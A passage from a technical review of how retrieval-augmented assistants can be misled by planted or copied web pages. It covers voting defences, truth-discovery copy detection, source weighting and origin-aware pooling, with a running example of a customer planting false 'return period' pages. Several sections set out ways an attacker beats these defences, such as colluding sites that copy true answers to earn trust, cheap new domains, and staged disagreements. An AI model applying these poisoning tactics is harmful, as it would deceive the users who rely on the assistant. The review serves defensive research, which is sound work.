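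Two mathematically more elaborate methods still need a clean majority. Tan and colleagues' method compares combinations of passages and requires more than half of the combinations to be clean. With ten passages taken two at a time, two planted passages leave 28 of the 45 pairs clean, but three leave only 21, which is less than half. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares how each passage changes the internal state of a separate language model. Its guarantee requires fewer than half of the passages to be planted, and it assumes that false passages change that state differently from clean ones.

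A defence could try to remove planted passages during retrieval, before the vote. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) gives an example of why this is difficult. A page that places Mount Everest in Spain is as relevant to a question about the mountain's location as one that places it between Nepal and Tibet.

### Answers spread across several passages

Reading passages separately also fails when no single passage contains the whole answer. Suppose one shop page lists heaters as large appliances and another allows 30 days for returning large appliances. Neither page alone answers the customer's question, so the model outputs "I don't know" for both. RobustRAG has no votes for the 30-day answer, and ReliabilityRAG removes both pages before it draws the graph. If a single false page gave 90 days, there would be no competing answer.

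Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that don't require combining passages. For questions that do, they suggest splitting the question into parts and running RobustRAG on each, but they haven't tested this. RobustRAG can also read passages in groups, which helps if the passages that need combining are in the same group. But groups of three turn ten passages into only four votes, and one planted passage can corrupt its whole group's vote.

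ReliabilityRAG's sampling could put both pages in the same sample, but would rarely do so. With the weights above, even pages ranked first and second among 50 have about a 31% chance of being drawn together at least once in 20 samples.

### When search rank is a sound signal

Xiang and colleagues rejected rank as evidence of reliability because attackers can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the RobustRAG paper, argue that search engine developers have spent more than two decades making rankings harder to manipulate. An attacker would have to get past the search engine's defenses before trying to change the result of the vote.

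Their experiments don't test the first step. The researchers chose the planted passage's position themselves, so the results show how well the defence works at each rank, not how hard it is to reach that rank. Because Google's results contained only short extracts, the team reordered them with a model that scores relevance to the question. Fayyaz and colleagues' tests of retrieval models showed that an attacker who controls a page's wording can influence that kind of score.

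Rank is a better signal of reliability when it depends on things an attacker can't easily create, such as a long record of links from established sites, and when honest pages compete to answer the same question. It means little in a data void, where a page like Germain's can rank first without being reliable. Rank can also reflect the platform's reputation instead of the author's, as with the paid articles on Baijiahao.

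Shen and colleagues suggest other signals for private collections, including the author's seniority and the date of the last update. Dates are risky if the attacker can set them. Tan and colleagues describe how the CorruptRAG attack presents the correct answer as outdated and a false one as the latest, so a system that favours recent pages could help the attack.

But ReliabilityRAG's weights don't have to come from rank. The shop could give its own pages 90% of the total weight and split the remaining 10% among all pages from unknown authors. The customer could then add any number of pages without raising w above 0.1, so the 97.86% figure would still hold. This protection depends on correctly identifying the shop's pages and on those pages being right.

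## Source accuracy and copied mistakes: data fusion and its use in RAG

The shop can give its own pages 90% of the weight because it knows which pages are its own. It knows much less about a consumer guide or a forum, and for many questions no source is official. A system then has to estimate from the claims which sources are usually right. Database researchers have worked on this problem since at least 2008, calling it data fusion or truth discovery. Their methods treat agreement between sources as evidence, so they also have to detect which sources agree only because one copied another.

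### What a second report adds

Suppose the return period for a heater is either 30 or 90 days and nothing yet favours either, so the odds are 1 to 1. Each new report changes the odds by the same rule:

new odds = old odds × P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false)

A site that is right 80% of the time gives 30 days. It would do so with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false, so the odds become 4 to 1 in favor of the claim. Then a second site, which is also right 80% of the time when it checks for itself, gives 30 days too.

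| How the second site gets its answers | Probability of this report if 30 days is true | Probability if it is false | New odds | Probability of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks for itself | 0.80 | 0.20 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Copies the first site | 1 | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Copies 80% of its answers and checks the rest | 0.96 | 0.84 | 4.6 to 1 | 82% |

A copy adds no evidence, because the second site would have repeated the first one's answer whether it was right or wrong. A system that treats four copies of one report as independent multiplies the odds by 4 for each copy and reaches 256 to 1, when the evidence supports only 4 to 1.

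Independence here means that the sites' errors are unrelated. Separate ownership doesn't guarantee this, since two sites that relied on the same outdated leaflet will make the same mistake.

### Votes weighted by accuracy

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this arithmetic into a voting rule. Each source has an accuracy A, the probability that a value it gives is true, which is the same thing as source reliability. Each question has one true answer and n false ones, and a source that is wrong is equally likely to give any of the false ones. A source is therefore nA/(1 − A) times as likely to give an answer if that answer is true as if another one is. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each source gets

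vote weight = ln( nA / (1 − A) )

and the answer with the highest total wins.

With ten false answers (n = 10), a source with 90% accuracy has a weight of 4.50 and one with 60% accuracy has a weight of 2.71. Two 60% sources that give the same answer have a combined weight of 5.42, so they outvote the 90% source. The model gives their answer a probability of 69% and the 90% source's answer 28%.

The two weaker sources win because they are unlikely to agree on a mistake. Two independent sources with 60% accuracy are both right 36% of the time, but with ten possible false answers they make the same mistake only 1.6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 / 10). If there were only one possible false answer, they would make the same mistake 16% of the time, and the strong source would win by 2.20 to 0.81. The rule therefore relies on mistakes being scattered. An attacker who plants "90 days" on two sites makes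 them share a mistake, which the formula treats as unlikely.

Nobody knows the accuracies in advance, so the method estimates them in a loop. It gives every source the same starting accuracy, calculates each answer's probability, and sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its answers. Then it recalculates the votes with the new weights and repeats until the accuracies settle. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes this mutual dependence between source accuracy and answer probability as the general principle of the field. An answer from a minority of sources can therefore win if those sources have done better on other questions.

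The loop can also make things worse. Dong and colleagues give an example in which five sources list the employers of five researchers. Source 1 is right about all five, source 2 about three and source 3 about two. Sources 4 and 5 copy source 3, and source 5 adds another error. A plain majority vote gets three researchers wrong because each of source 3's mistakes has three votes. Sources 3 and 4 agree with the majority every time, so they look the most accurate, and weighting votes by accuracy gives their mistakes more weight.

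The 2008 method TruthFinder fails in this way. It multiplies the sources' chances of being wrong, much as BeliefMem does with repeated observations, and uses one fixed factor to reduce the effect of copying. Dong and colleagues report that it accepts every value from source 3.

### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) explains how to detect copying between data sources by comparing it to detecting cheating in a multiple-choice test. Two pupils with the same right answers may both have studied, but the same wrong answers suggest that one copied.

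A shared false answer is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared true one. Suppose two sources are each 80% accurate, each question has 50 possible false answers, and a copier copies 80% of its answers. A shared true answer multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, because accurate sources would often agree anyway. A shared false answer multiplies them by about 200. It would take 29 shared true answers to match the evidence from one shared false answer. If the two sources give different answers, the odds fall to a fifth of what they were.

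Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Scaling up Copy Detection*, work through an example with ten sources that list the capitals of five US states. They assume that any two sources have an 80% chance of being independent and a 10% chance of copying in each direction, so the odds of copying start at 1 to 4. Sources 2 and 3 are each only 20% accurate. The last column converts the paper's logarithmic scores into multipliers.

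| State | Source 2 | Source 3 | Kind of evidence | Multiplies the odds of copying by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Atlantic | Atlantic | Same false answer | 49 |
| Arizona | Phoenix | Phoenix | Same true answer | 5 |
| New York | New York | New York | Same false answer | 47 |
| Florida | Miami | Miami | Same false answer | 46 |
| Texas | Houston | Arlington | Different answers | 0.2 |

Together these multiply the odds against independence by more than 100,000, and the probability that the two sources are independent falls to 0.00004. Even their shared correct answer, Phoenix, is evidence against independence, because two independent sources that are usually wrong would seldom both be right.

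Sources 0 and 1 also give the same answer for four states, but all four answers are true and both sources have 99% accuracy, so each shared answer multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.01. Together, the four answers lower the probability of independence from 0.80 to 0.79.

Those calculations use the accuracies and answer probabilities from the end of the loop. In the first round, the method gave "New York" an 84% probability of being the capital of New York State and the true capital, Albany, 7%. Three sources supported each of these answers and three more supported Buffalo, so counting votes would have produced a three-way tie. Albany led with 77% by the second round and had 94% by the fifth. It probably overtook "New York" because the sources behind "New York" also shared mistakes about other states, which was evidence that they were copies.

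### Discounting copied votes

A copier may still have checked some answers, so the method reduces its vote instead of deleting it. It takes the sources behind an answer one at a time. The first gets a full vote, and each later source S gets the fraction

I(S) = product, over the sources already counted, of (1 − c × P)

where P is the probability that one of the two sources copied the other, and c is the probability that a copier copies any given answer. With c = 0.8 and certain copying, three sources count as 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24 votes. More copies bring the total closer to 1.25 but never past it. If P is only 0.4, the three sources count as 2.14 votes. The method then multiplies each source's fraction by its accuracy weight.

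The table shows the loop running on the five lists of employers. The last two columns show the total support for two answers for the employer of a researcher named Carey. UCI is correct, and BEA is the mistake that sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3.

| Round | Accuracy of source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 | Support for UCI | Support for BEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
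| 1 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.61 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 1.68 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 2.12 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.51 | 2.14 |
| 11 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 4.73 | 1.47 |

The copied mistake leads for three rounds, and the true answer overtakes it in the fourth. By round 11 the estimates are close to the sources' actual accuracies of 100%, 60%, 40%, 40% and 20%.

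Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, report a test on the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for 1,263 books. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Plain voting was right for 71% of them, weighting by accuracy for 79%, discounting copies for 83%, and both together for 87%. Discounting copies therefore helped more than weighting by accuracy. The bookstores that others copied most weren't especially reliable, and a vote among the ten most copied was right only 58% of the time.

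The bookstores copied for convenience, without trying to hide it or to promote a particular answer. The results also depend on the data and the method. Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014) compared 12 methods in *Truth Discovery Algorithms* and found that none was consistently the most accurate.

Copy detection is slow because it compares pairs of sources. On the bookstore data, the combined method took 186 seconds, while plain voting took 0.2 seconds. *Scaling up Copy Detection* describes ways to make the detection step 100 to 1,000 times faster, mainly by checking probable shared mistakes first and skipping pairs that have none.

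### Reliability-Aware RAG

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) brought accuracy-weighted voting to RAG. Its system, Reliability-Aware RAG (RA-RAG), keeps each source's documents separate and has the model answer the question once from each source. It then groups answers that mean the same thing and adds up the weights of the sources that gave each group's answers. RA-RAG gives each source one vote however many passages the source contains, whereas RobustRAG gives each passage one vote.

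To set the weights, RA-RAG generates check questions from the sources' documents and runs the same kind of loop. All weights start at 1. The system takes the winning answer to each check question as true and calculates w, the share of a source's answers that match the winners, ignoring questions that the source doesn't answer. With N sources, the new weight is

v = N × w − 1

In one example, RA-RAG queries six sources about when a television series returned. Two answer November 2018, one answers November 2017, which is correct, and three have no answer. An equal vote would pick 2018. RA-RAG has estimated the reliability of the first two sources at 0.26 and 0.32 and that of the third at 0.89. Its weighted vote therefore gives 2018 a total of 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48 and 2017 a total of 4.34, so it picks 2017.

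A language model can distort these estimates by answering from what it learned in training. When Llama 3 8B received irrelevant documents, it still gave the correct answer 26% of the time, which would have counted in the source's favor. A second model therefore checks whether each answer follows from the documents and, if not, replaces it with "I don't know". This reduced the rate to 4%.

For the main attack test, Hwang and colleagues built nine artificial sources. The honest sources were right 90% of the time and the unreliable ones 10% of the time. Each source covered about 60% of the questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B.

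| Unreliable sources among the nine | Plain RAG | RobustRAG | Equal vote per source | RA-RAG | Vote with the true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | 67.6 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| 3 | 50.3 | 54.0 | 68.6 | 71.7 | 71.9 |
| 5 | 40.9 | 36.8 | 55.7 | 67.2 | 67.0 |
| 7 | 29.4 | 20.1 | 32.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

RA-RAG did about as well as a vote that used the sources' true reliabilities, even when seven of the nine sources were unreliable. But each unreliable source's answer was drawn independently at random from nine wrong ones, so their votes usually scattered while the reliable sources agreed. The comparison with plain RAG and RobustRAG is also uneven, because those two retrieved ten documents in total, while RA-RAG retrieved three from every source.

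The team also estimated the reliability of three real people by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates for two politicians were 0.175 and 0.539, compared with 0.165 and 0.606 based on verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For an account on X that posts breaking news, the estimate was 0.660 and the true figure was 0.738. The system judged individual claims correctly about 94% of the time for the politicians but only 80% for the account, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to a lack of other coverage of recent events. A small shop's return policy would be hard to check for the same reason, since few other sources would cover it.

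### Knowledge-Based Trust

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google had already estimated source accuracy for a large part of the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), which scored websites by whether their facts were correct. Search engines had mostly relied on signals such as links, which measure popularity. The researchers point out that gossip sites often rank high on links without being reliable.

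Sixteen programs read web pages and extracted facts in a fixed form, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The team used the resulting 2.8 billion facts to estimate the accuracy of 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. They report that a manual check of some results supported the method.

The extraction programs made far more mistakes than the pages did, so the method has to separate the two kinds of error. In one example, five programs read eight pages about Obama's nationality and produce "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times, but only four of the pages give USA and two give Kenya. The programs that usually agree are probably reading correctly, so the method can treat most of the other "Kenya" results as extraction errors. Otherwise, accurate pages would lose trust over statements they never contained, and a page read by several programs would count as several reports.

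The method doesn't do the same for pages that copy each other. Its formulas assume that web sources are independent, and the team describes copy detection across billions of sources as an open problem. A network of sites that repeat one another's claims would therefore count as many separate sources.

### Reliability by source type

A simpler approach sets the weights by hand. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiply each document's similarity to the question by a fixed number for its type of source. Peer-reviewed work gets 0.95, government 0.90, established news 0.75, organisations' reports 0.70, blogs 0.50, user posts 0.40, unknown sources 0.35 and AI-generated text 0.30. This needs no loop to estimate the weights, and publishing more pages doesn't raise them.

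The test used only 120 health documents, ten of them planted, and ten questions. The system retrieved 15 candidates per question and kept the best five after reweighting. The share of results on the right topic rose from 48% to 72%. Relevance was scored without regard to source type, so the relevant documents in this collection probably tended to come from the highly weighted types.

The planted documents were harder to remove. Their share of the results fell only from 32% to 28%, or from 16 to 14 of the 50 places. It fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. The small drop is surprising, since an AI-generated document needs more than three times the similarity of a peer-reviewed one to tie with it. The 15 candidates for each question may often have included too few documents from better sources to fill its five places.

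All the planted documents in this comparison were truthfully labeled as user posts or AI-generated text. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that an attacker could give a false document a high-reliability label and avoid the penalty. They also found that documents with such labels were harder to suppress.

### Colluding sources

Estimated weights have a different weakness. An attacker who controls several sources can make those sources support one another. Suppose RA-RAG has five sites as sources for questions about the shop, one owned by the shop and four by the heater customer. It generates ten check questions. The customer's sites copy the shop's correct answers to nine of them and answer "90 days" to the tenth.

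All weights start at 1, so 90 days wins by 4 to 1. The customer's sites have now matched the winning answer ten times out of ten and the shop nine times, so each of the customer's sites gets a weight of 4 and the shop gets 3.5. In the next round, 90 days wins by 16 to 3.5, and the weights stop changing. The loop has rated the shop as less reliable about its own policy than the customer's sites, which misstate it.

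One of RA-RAG's efficiency measures would then make the result worse. RA-RAG queries only the four most reliable sources that can answer a question. With 1,000 sources, this reduces model calls per question from 1,000 to fewer than nine, and accuracy falls only from 78.0% to 76.8%. The limit also keeps out low-rated sites, however many there are. But here the customer's sites take all four places, so the assistant never queries the shop.

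Honest sources could prevent this if enough of them covered the same facts. An attacker could get around them by filling the sites with claims that no other source mentions. RA-RAG generates check questions from the sources' own documents, so some questions would concern those claims. Only the attacker's sites would contain answers, and because those answers would agree, each site would earn a perfect score.

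Copy detection should make collusion harder, but it depends on identifying which answers are false. Once the method accepts a colluding group's answers to several questions, it counts the honest answers as false. Two honest sites that agree on the correct answers then appear to share mistakes, so the method can discount them as copies. Something similar happened briefly in the example about employers, where the first round gave an 87% probability of copying between sources 1 and 2, although they were independent. Dong and colleagues also warn that if the method ignores copying at the start, a heavily duplicated source can dominate the first round, and its copiers then seem to share only true answers.

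An outside reference would give the loop a better starting point. Knowledge-Based Trust can set its initial accuracies by comparing each site's facts with Freebase, an existing database. The shop could similarly score sources only on questions it can already answer. That would stop false sites from gaining trust by confirming one another's obscure claims, though they could still copy correct answers to the shop's questions.

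### New sites and earned trust

A new site has no record, so the method has to assume an accuracy for it. Dong and colleagues start every source at 80% in the example about employers, and Knowledge-Based Trust uses the same default. With ten possible false answers, 80% accuracy gives a new site a weight of 3.69. Two new sites together have 7.38, more than the 6.90 of an established site that is right 99% of the time. An attacker who can register domains cheaply would need only two to outweigh the established site, unless the method recognised one as a copy.

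A lower default reduces this advantage. At an accuracy of 1/(n + 1), or about 9% here, a new source has no weight. But an honest new source would also have no influence until it had built up a record, and some sources may never do so. For example, Google's programs could extract only a single fact from each of more than a billion pages.

Knowledge-Based Trust combines such pages with others from the same website. A false page on a site that hosts other people's articles could then benefit from the site's record, just as the paid articles benefited from Baijiahao's standing.

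An attacker can also build a good record by copying correct facts about household appliances before publishing the one false claim that matters. After 99 true answers and one lie, a site's accuracy is still 99%, even if the system catches the lie. The average gives equal weight to a kettle's wattage and a refund worth hundreds of pounds. Separate scores for each topic would help, but each would be based on fewer answers.

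Copy detection would probably not expose the preparation, because accurate sites are expected to agree even if neither copies the other. If two sites appear 99% accurate, 100 shared true answers together multiply the odds of copying by only about 2.2. With the settings from the state-capitals example, the probability that the sites are independent would fall from 80% to 64%.

Hwang and colleagues also recognise that someone could hack a reliable account and use it to publish false information. RA-RAG updates its weights only periodically, so the account would keep its high weight until the next update. They consider such cases uncommon and suggest continuous updates as future work. Faster updates would limit a long series of lies, but a single lie is enough to mislead the heater customer.

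### One shared false claim

The customer's four pages make the same claim and may have nothing else in common. If 90 days were already known to be false, the shared mistake would be strong evidence of copying, but the system would no longer need to detect copying to reject the claim.

Suppose instead that the system considers 90 days equally likely to be true or false. Assume also that each site is 80% accurate, that there are ten possible false answers, and that the starting odds are the same as before. The two sites might agree because the claim is true, so their agreement multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.4. The probability that the sites are independent falls from 80% to about 73%, and the four pages still count as 2.9 votes under the discount formula.

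More shared claims would provide more evidence, but many sources answer few of the same questions. In the bookstore data, fewer than 1% of the pairs had at least ten books in common. An attacker can also hide the connection between sites. Berti-Equille and colleagues list several ways ordinary copiers escape notice, including copying only some of the data, reformatting it and updating it late. An attacker could also make the sites disagree about minor facts. Each disagreement divides the odds of copying by five, so in the earlier example with 80% accuracy, four disagreements would more than cancel the evidence from one known shared mistake. But at least one site is wrong in each disagreement, which lowers its accuracy score.

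These methods compare answers and ignore wording, so they also miss the most obvious evidence in the heater case, that the four pages are identical. A duplicate filter would catch them but might miss rewritten versions.

Copied false pages might win even when the method is certain that they are copies. Suppose the shop's site has earned an accuracy of 90% and the customer's sites have the default of 80%. One false page would score 3.69 and lose to the shop's 4.50. Four pages known to be copies count as 1.248 votes, so they score 4.60 and win. The extra 0.248 of a vote allows for the possibility that a copier checked the claim itself. Setting c to 1 would remove it and let the shop win, but a site that copies most of its data would then lose its vote even on a claim it had really checked.

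## Counting evidence origins instead of reports

Copy detection looks for mistakes that sources share, so it is of little use when the heater customer's four pages have only one claim in common. Research from 2026 separates the question of how much weight several reports deserve, once a system knows which evidence origins they came from, from the question of how the system could identify those origins. The first question has fairly precise answers, but the second is still mostly unsolved.

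### Sixteen reports from one memo

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) gives the example of three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. If one has read the firm's accounts, another has its bank payment data and another has interviewed its suppliers, their agreement is strong evidence. If all three have read the same credit-rating report, they may still write different and detailed arguments, but those arguments all rest on one piece of evidence.

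Bara calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information for someone who already has the other reports:

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

Θ is the unknown fact, R is the set of reports received so far, Z is the new report, and I is the information that Z adds about Θ. The definition doesn't depend on who wrote a report or how it is worded. The customer's second, third and fourth pages fit it, as would an honest summary of a page the system already has.

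To measure the effect of miscounting, Bara had a small language model read invented memos about companies' quarterly revenue. Each memo gives one division's revenue directly, another's as a percentage of that figure, and a third's as growth on an earlier quarter, so the model has to calculate the total. The total implied by a memo is typically off by about 50, on a true revenue of around 500, and the model makes further mistakes in reading and calculating. If sixteen copies of the model read the same memo, their reports all contain the memo's error.

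Bara then compared two rules for pooling the reports into one estimate with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. They differ in how much error they expect to remain:

naive pooling, n reports: (σ² + ν²) / n

origin-aware pooling, m reports of one memo: σ² + ν² / m

Here σ² is the variance (average squared size) of the memo's error, and ν² is the variance of the model's own error. Naive pooling assumes both shrink as reports accumulate. Origin-aware pooling shrinks only the model's error, because the memo's error is the same in every report. If there are several memos, origin-aware pooling applies the formula to each and then combines the memos as independent evidence.

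The table applies both rules to sixteen reports, using Bara's estimates of 2,519 for σ² and 5,108 for ν². The last two columns give the typical error expected under each rule, before applying any prior assumption about revenue.

| Memos | Reports per memo | Expected error, naive | Expected error, origin-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 22 | 53 |
| 2 | 8 | 22 | 40 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 31 |
| 8 | 2 | 22 | 25 |
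| 16 | 1 | 22 | 22 |

Naive pooling gives the same error estimate however many memos the reports come from, so its intervals are far too narrow when there is only one memo. Across 300 invented companies, those intervals contained the true revenue only 40% of the time, compared with 86% for origin-aware pooling. With sixteen memos, each report has its own origin, so the naive assumption is correct and both methods give the same intervals, which contained the true revenue 92.7% of the time.

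Adding reports without adding memos made naive pooling worse. Its coverage fell from 94% with one report to 26% with 32.

Bara had first checked the formulas in a simulation that used no language models and drew 60,000 random cases for each combination of report and origin counts. With sixteen reports and one origin, naive pooling covered the truth 52% of the time and origin-aware pooling 95%. The simulated readers made independent mistakes, as the origin-aware formula assumes.

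Origin-aware pooling reached only 86% coverage in the experiment because the language model's separate readings of one memo tended to go wrong in the same way, with a correlation of 0.72 between their errors. Averaging 32 reports instead of using one reduced the typical error only from 96 to 87, while independent errors would have reduced it to about 52. A version of the rule that also allowed for shared errors brought coverage back to between 94% and 95%. Bara decided to test this correction after seeing the simpler rule fail, but estimated the correlation from a separate set of companies.

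These results come from one small model and one artificial task, so the percentages won't carry over to other systems. But more readings of the same document can't remove the document's own error, and this should hold for other systems because it follows from the formula. Asking one model to read a page several times may not remove much of the model's own error either.

### Merging records before the model reads them

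Bara's rules pool numbers, but a RAG system passes text to a language model, which weighs it in its own way. Liu and colleagues' method therefore works on the text. Given a list of which records share an origin, it deletes repeated passages within each group, keeps passages that add information, and gives the model one record per group.

Errors in that list can go either way. Suppose the shop's assistant retrieves four records about the heater:

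1. One of the customer's pages, which gives 90 days.
2. Another of the customer's pages, which also gives 90 days.
3. The shop's policy page, which gives 30 days.
4. A consumer group's account of trying to return a heater on day 31 and getting no refund.

The customer's pages all share one origin. The policy page and the consumer group's account have separate origins, because the group tested the policy instead of reading about it.

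| Grouping | Groups | Origins for 30 days | Origins for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | {1, 2}, {3}, {4} | 2 | 1 |
| False split | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 2 | 2 |
| False merge | {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 1 | 1 |

Wrongly splitting one origin into two gives the customer's answer an extra vote, and wrongly merging two origins into one takes a vote from the true answer, 30 days. Either mistake turns the true answer's lead into a tie.

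To measure both errors, Liu and colleagues gave four small open models disputed questions and 160 words of evidence for one side. They presented the same words in the same order, either as one record or as four records of 40 words. When all the words came from one document, splitting them into four records raised the probability of that side's answer by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. When the words came from four documents, merging them into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points.

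These two ranges are almost the same, although four documents should count for more than one. The models seem to have responded to the number of records, not to where the words came from.

Some of the effect came from formatting, since four records also have more headers and labels than one record. A control gave every prompt six slots and the same length, and changed only the number of slots containing the text. The effects kept the same direction in all 16 comparisons but shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points, and four of the 16 were too uncertain to rule out zero.

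A merged record should keep the content of all the records it combines. A merged record with all four passages from a document moved the models 3 to 30 points further than a record with only one of them. In the heater example, two pages from the shop might share an origin, but only one might mention that the buyer needs a receipt.

The team also tested invented products, using four records that retold one advertising brief in different genres. Presenting the records separately instead of together raised the product's probability by 10 to 27 points in three models but lowered it by 4 in Mistral-7B. Order could matter even more. When the four records came from separate origins, keeping them separate raised Qwen3-8B's preference for the product by 41 points, but lowered it by 50 when the team reversed the order of the prompt. Grouping therefore controls how many records the model receives per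 origin but doesn't guarantee that the model weighs them equally.

### Repeated evidence in an agent's search

An agent that searches for its own evidence can also waste effort on copies. In *GraphEcho*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that explore a graph, a network of linked pieces of information. One study might appear in the graph as a result, a conclusion and a table entry, giving the agent three paths to the same evidence.

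The team first showed models the evidence directly. They used 200 invented claims and varied the number of paths and the number of origins separately. When they compared five paths from one origin with five paths from five origins, they kept the wording of the evidence the same. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to a claim when all the evidence supported it.

| Model | 1 origin, 1 path | 1 origin, 5 paths | 5 origins, 5 paths |
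|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.2% | 71.7% | 79.6% |

Qwen3-4B treated five paths to one study almost like five separate studies. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini did better because repetition lowered their confidence and separate origins raised it. But a model's confidence doesn't reliably show whether it has counted correctly. When asked to count the origins, Qwen3-8B answered five instead of one.

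The models then explored the graphs themselves, taking at most six steps. Each graph in the main comparison contained one study for the claim and one against it, so the correct verdict was "mixed". For all four agents, adding four more paths to the supporting study raised the share of steps that revisited known evidence by 6 to 39 percentage points.

Accuracy fell by 62 points for GPT-5-mini and 11 for Qwen3-4B, and rose for the other two models. For all four models, it rose or fell with the share of available origins that the agent found, which suggests that the extra paths did harm when they led an agent to miss the opposing study. An attacker could exploit this by publishing copies to use up an agent's search, though Wang and colleagues didn't test deliberate attacks.

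### Telling a model to count each origin once

The simplest remedy is to label the origins and tell the model to count each one once. In GraphEcho this did not help. The Qwen3-4B agent gave the right verdict 42.5% of the time with origin labels alone and 42.1% with both the labels and the instruction. Merging equivalent paths before the search raised accuracy to 83.3%, partly because it left the agent with fewer places to search.

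Training the agent to seek new origins did slightly better, at 87.1%, but also taught it to stop early. The trained agent found 80% of the available origins, compared with 96% for the agent with merged paths. On real scientific claims, it was 3.6 points less accurate than before training.

Liu and colleagues had similar results with a rule that counts records from the same source only once. The rule reduced the effect of copies by a useful amount in only three of eight combinations of model and dataset. Even when given a map from records to origins, three of their small models correctly judged whether two records shared an origin only 50 to 59% of the time, little better than guessing.

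Larger models can follow the instruction, but following it can make their answers worse. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a test in which the correct probability is always known. Each case has a hidden yes-or-no fact and three reports from each of two independent sources. Each report has a 65% chance of being right. The prompt gives all the numbers needed to calculate the exact posterior, the probability that follows from the evidence by Bayes' rule.

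Errors can arise in the source or in the reports of it. At one extreme, the source is always right, but each report has an independent 35% chance of being wrong, as if three people with poor memories had read the shop's correct policy page. Three matching reports are then worth three independent ones. At the other extreme, the reports are always faithful, but the source is wrong 35% of the time, so the second and third reports add nothing. Between these extremes, each additional matching report adds something, but less than the one before. At the level that Shao and colleagues label 0.3, the second matching report is worth about half an independent report and the third less than a fifth.

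The instruction was to use only the earliest report from each source. The table shows how this instruction changed the average squared distance between a model's answer and the exact posterior.

| Model | Reports with independent errors | Reports that only repeat the source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.044 worse | no change |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.044 worse | no change |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.030 worse | 0.030 better |
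| GPT-6 Luna | 0.014 better | 0.003 better (not clearly different from zero) |

Without the instruction, Opus and Sol had given almost exactly the right probability in nearly every case. With it, they followed it exactly and discarded good evidence. A squared distance of 0.044 corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Haiku tended to give agreeing reports too much weight, so the instruction made it more accurate when the reports were effectively copies and less accurate when they weren't. Luna had mostly repeated the prompt's starting probability. The instruction improved its answers by making it use the evidence more, but it hardly ever gave the answer the instruction called for.

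So the instruction does weaken evidence that isn't a copy, and the fact that a model follows it is only weak evidence that it helps. Shao and colleagues also cite a study that found a much smaller loss in the same direction. In that study, statements about sources reduced the influence of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, or about 1 to 3 percentage points for a claim near 50%.

A gentler note avoided most of the damage. It told the models that copies and rewordings add nothing but that different reports from one source may add something. None of the four models lost more than 0.0002 with this note. But it helped less where the strict instruction had worked, improving Haiku's answers about pure repeats by only 0.003.

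The strict instruction also keeps only the earliest report from each source, so an attacker who controls the order of the reports can decide which one counts. Taking the majority of each source's reports instead would have lost less than half as much accuracy when the errors were independent.

Opus and Sol were also given the exact error rates and level of dependence, which the shop's assistant wouldn't have. With those numbers, both models gave the exact answer in all 998 cases. When Shao and colleagues replaced the numbers with a verbal description, Opus gave the exact answer in 319 cases and Sol in 435. These models can weigh dependent evidence well if someone tells them how dependent it is, but nobody does that on the open web.

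### The same text with different origins

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the origins. A real system would have to infer them, and Bara proves that text alone is not always enough to do so.

Suppose a return period is equally likely to be 30 or 90 days, and two pages that are each right 70% of the time both give 30 days. If their authors checked separately, the probability of 30 days is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84.5%. If one page copied the other, it is 70%. The text is identical in both cases, so a system that sees only the text must give the same probability either way. The best compromise, about 77%, is off by about 7 points in each case. Knowing each page's accuracy doesn't help, because the calculation already uses it.

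More generally, Liu and colleagues state that a text-only method can recover every grouping correctly only if identical text always comes with the same grouping. Honest reports of simple facts will often break this condition, since there are few ways to write "returns within 30 days".

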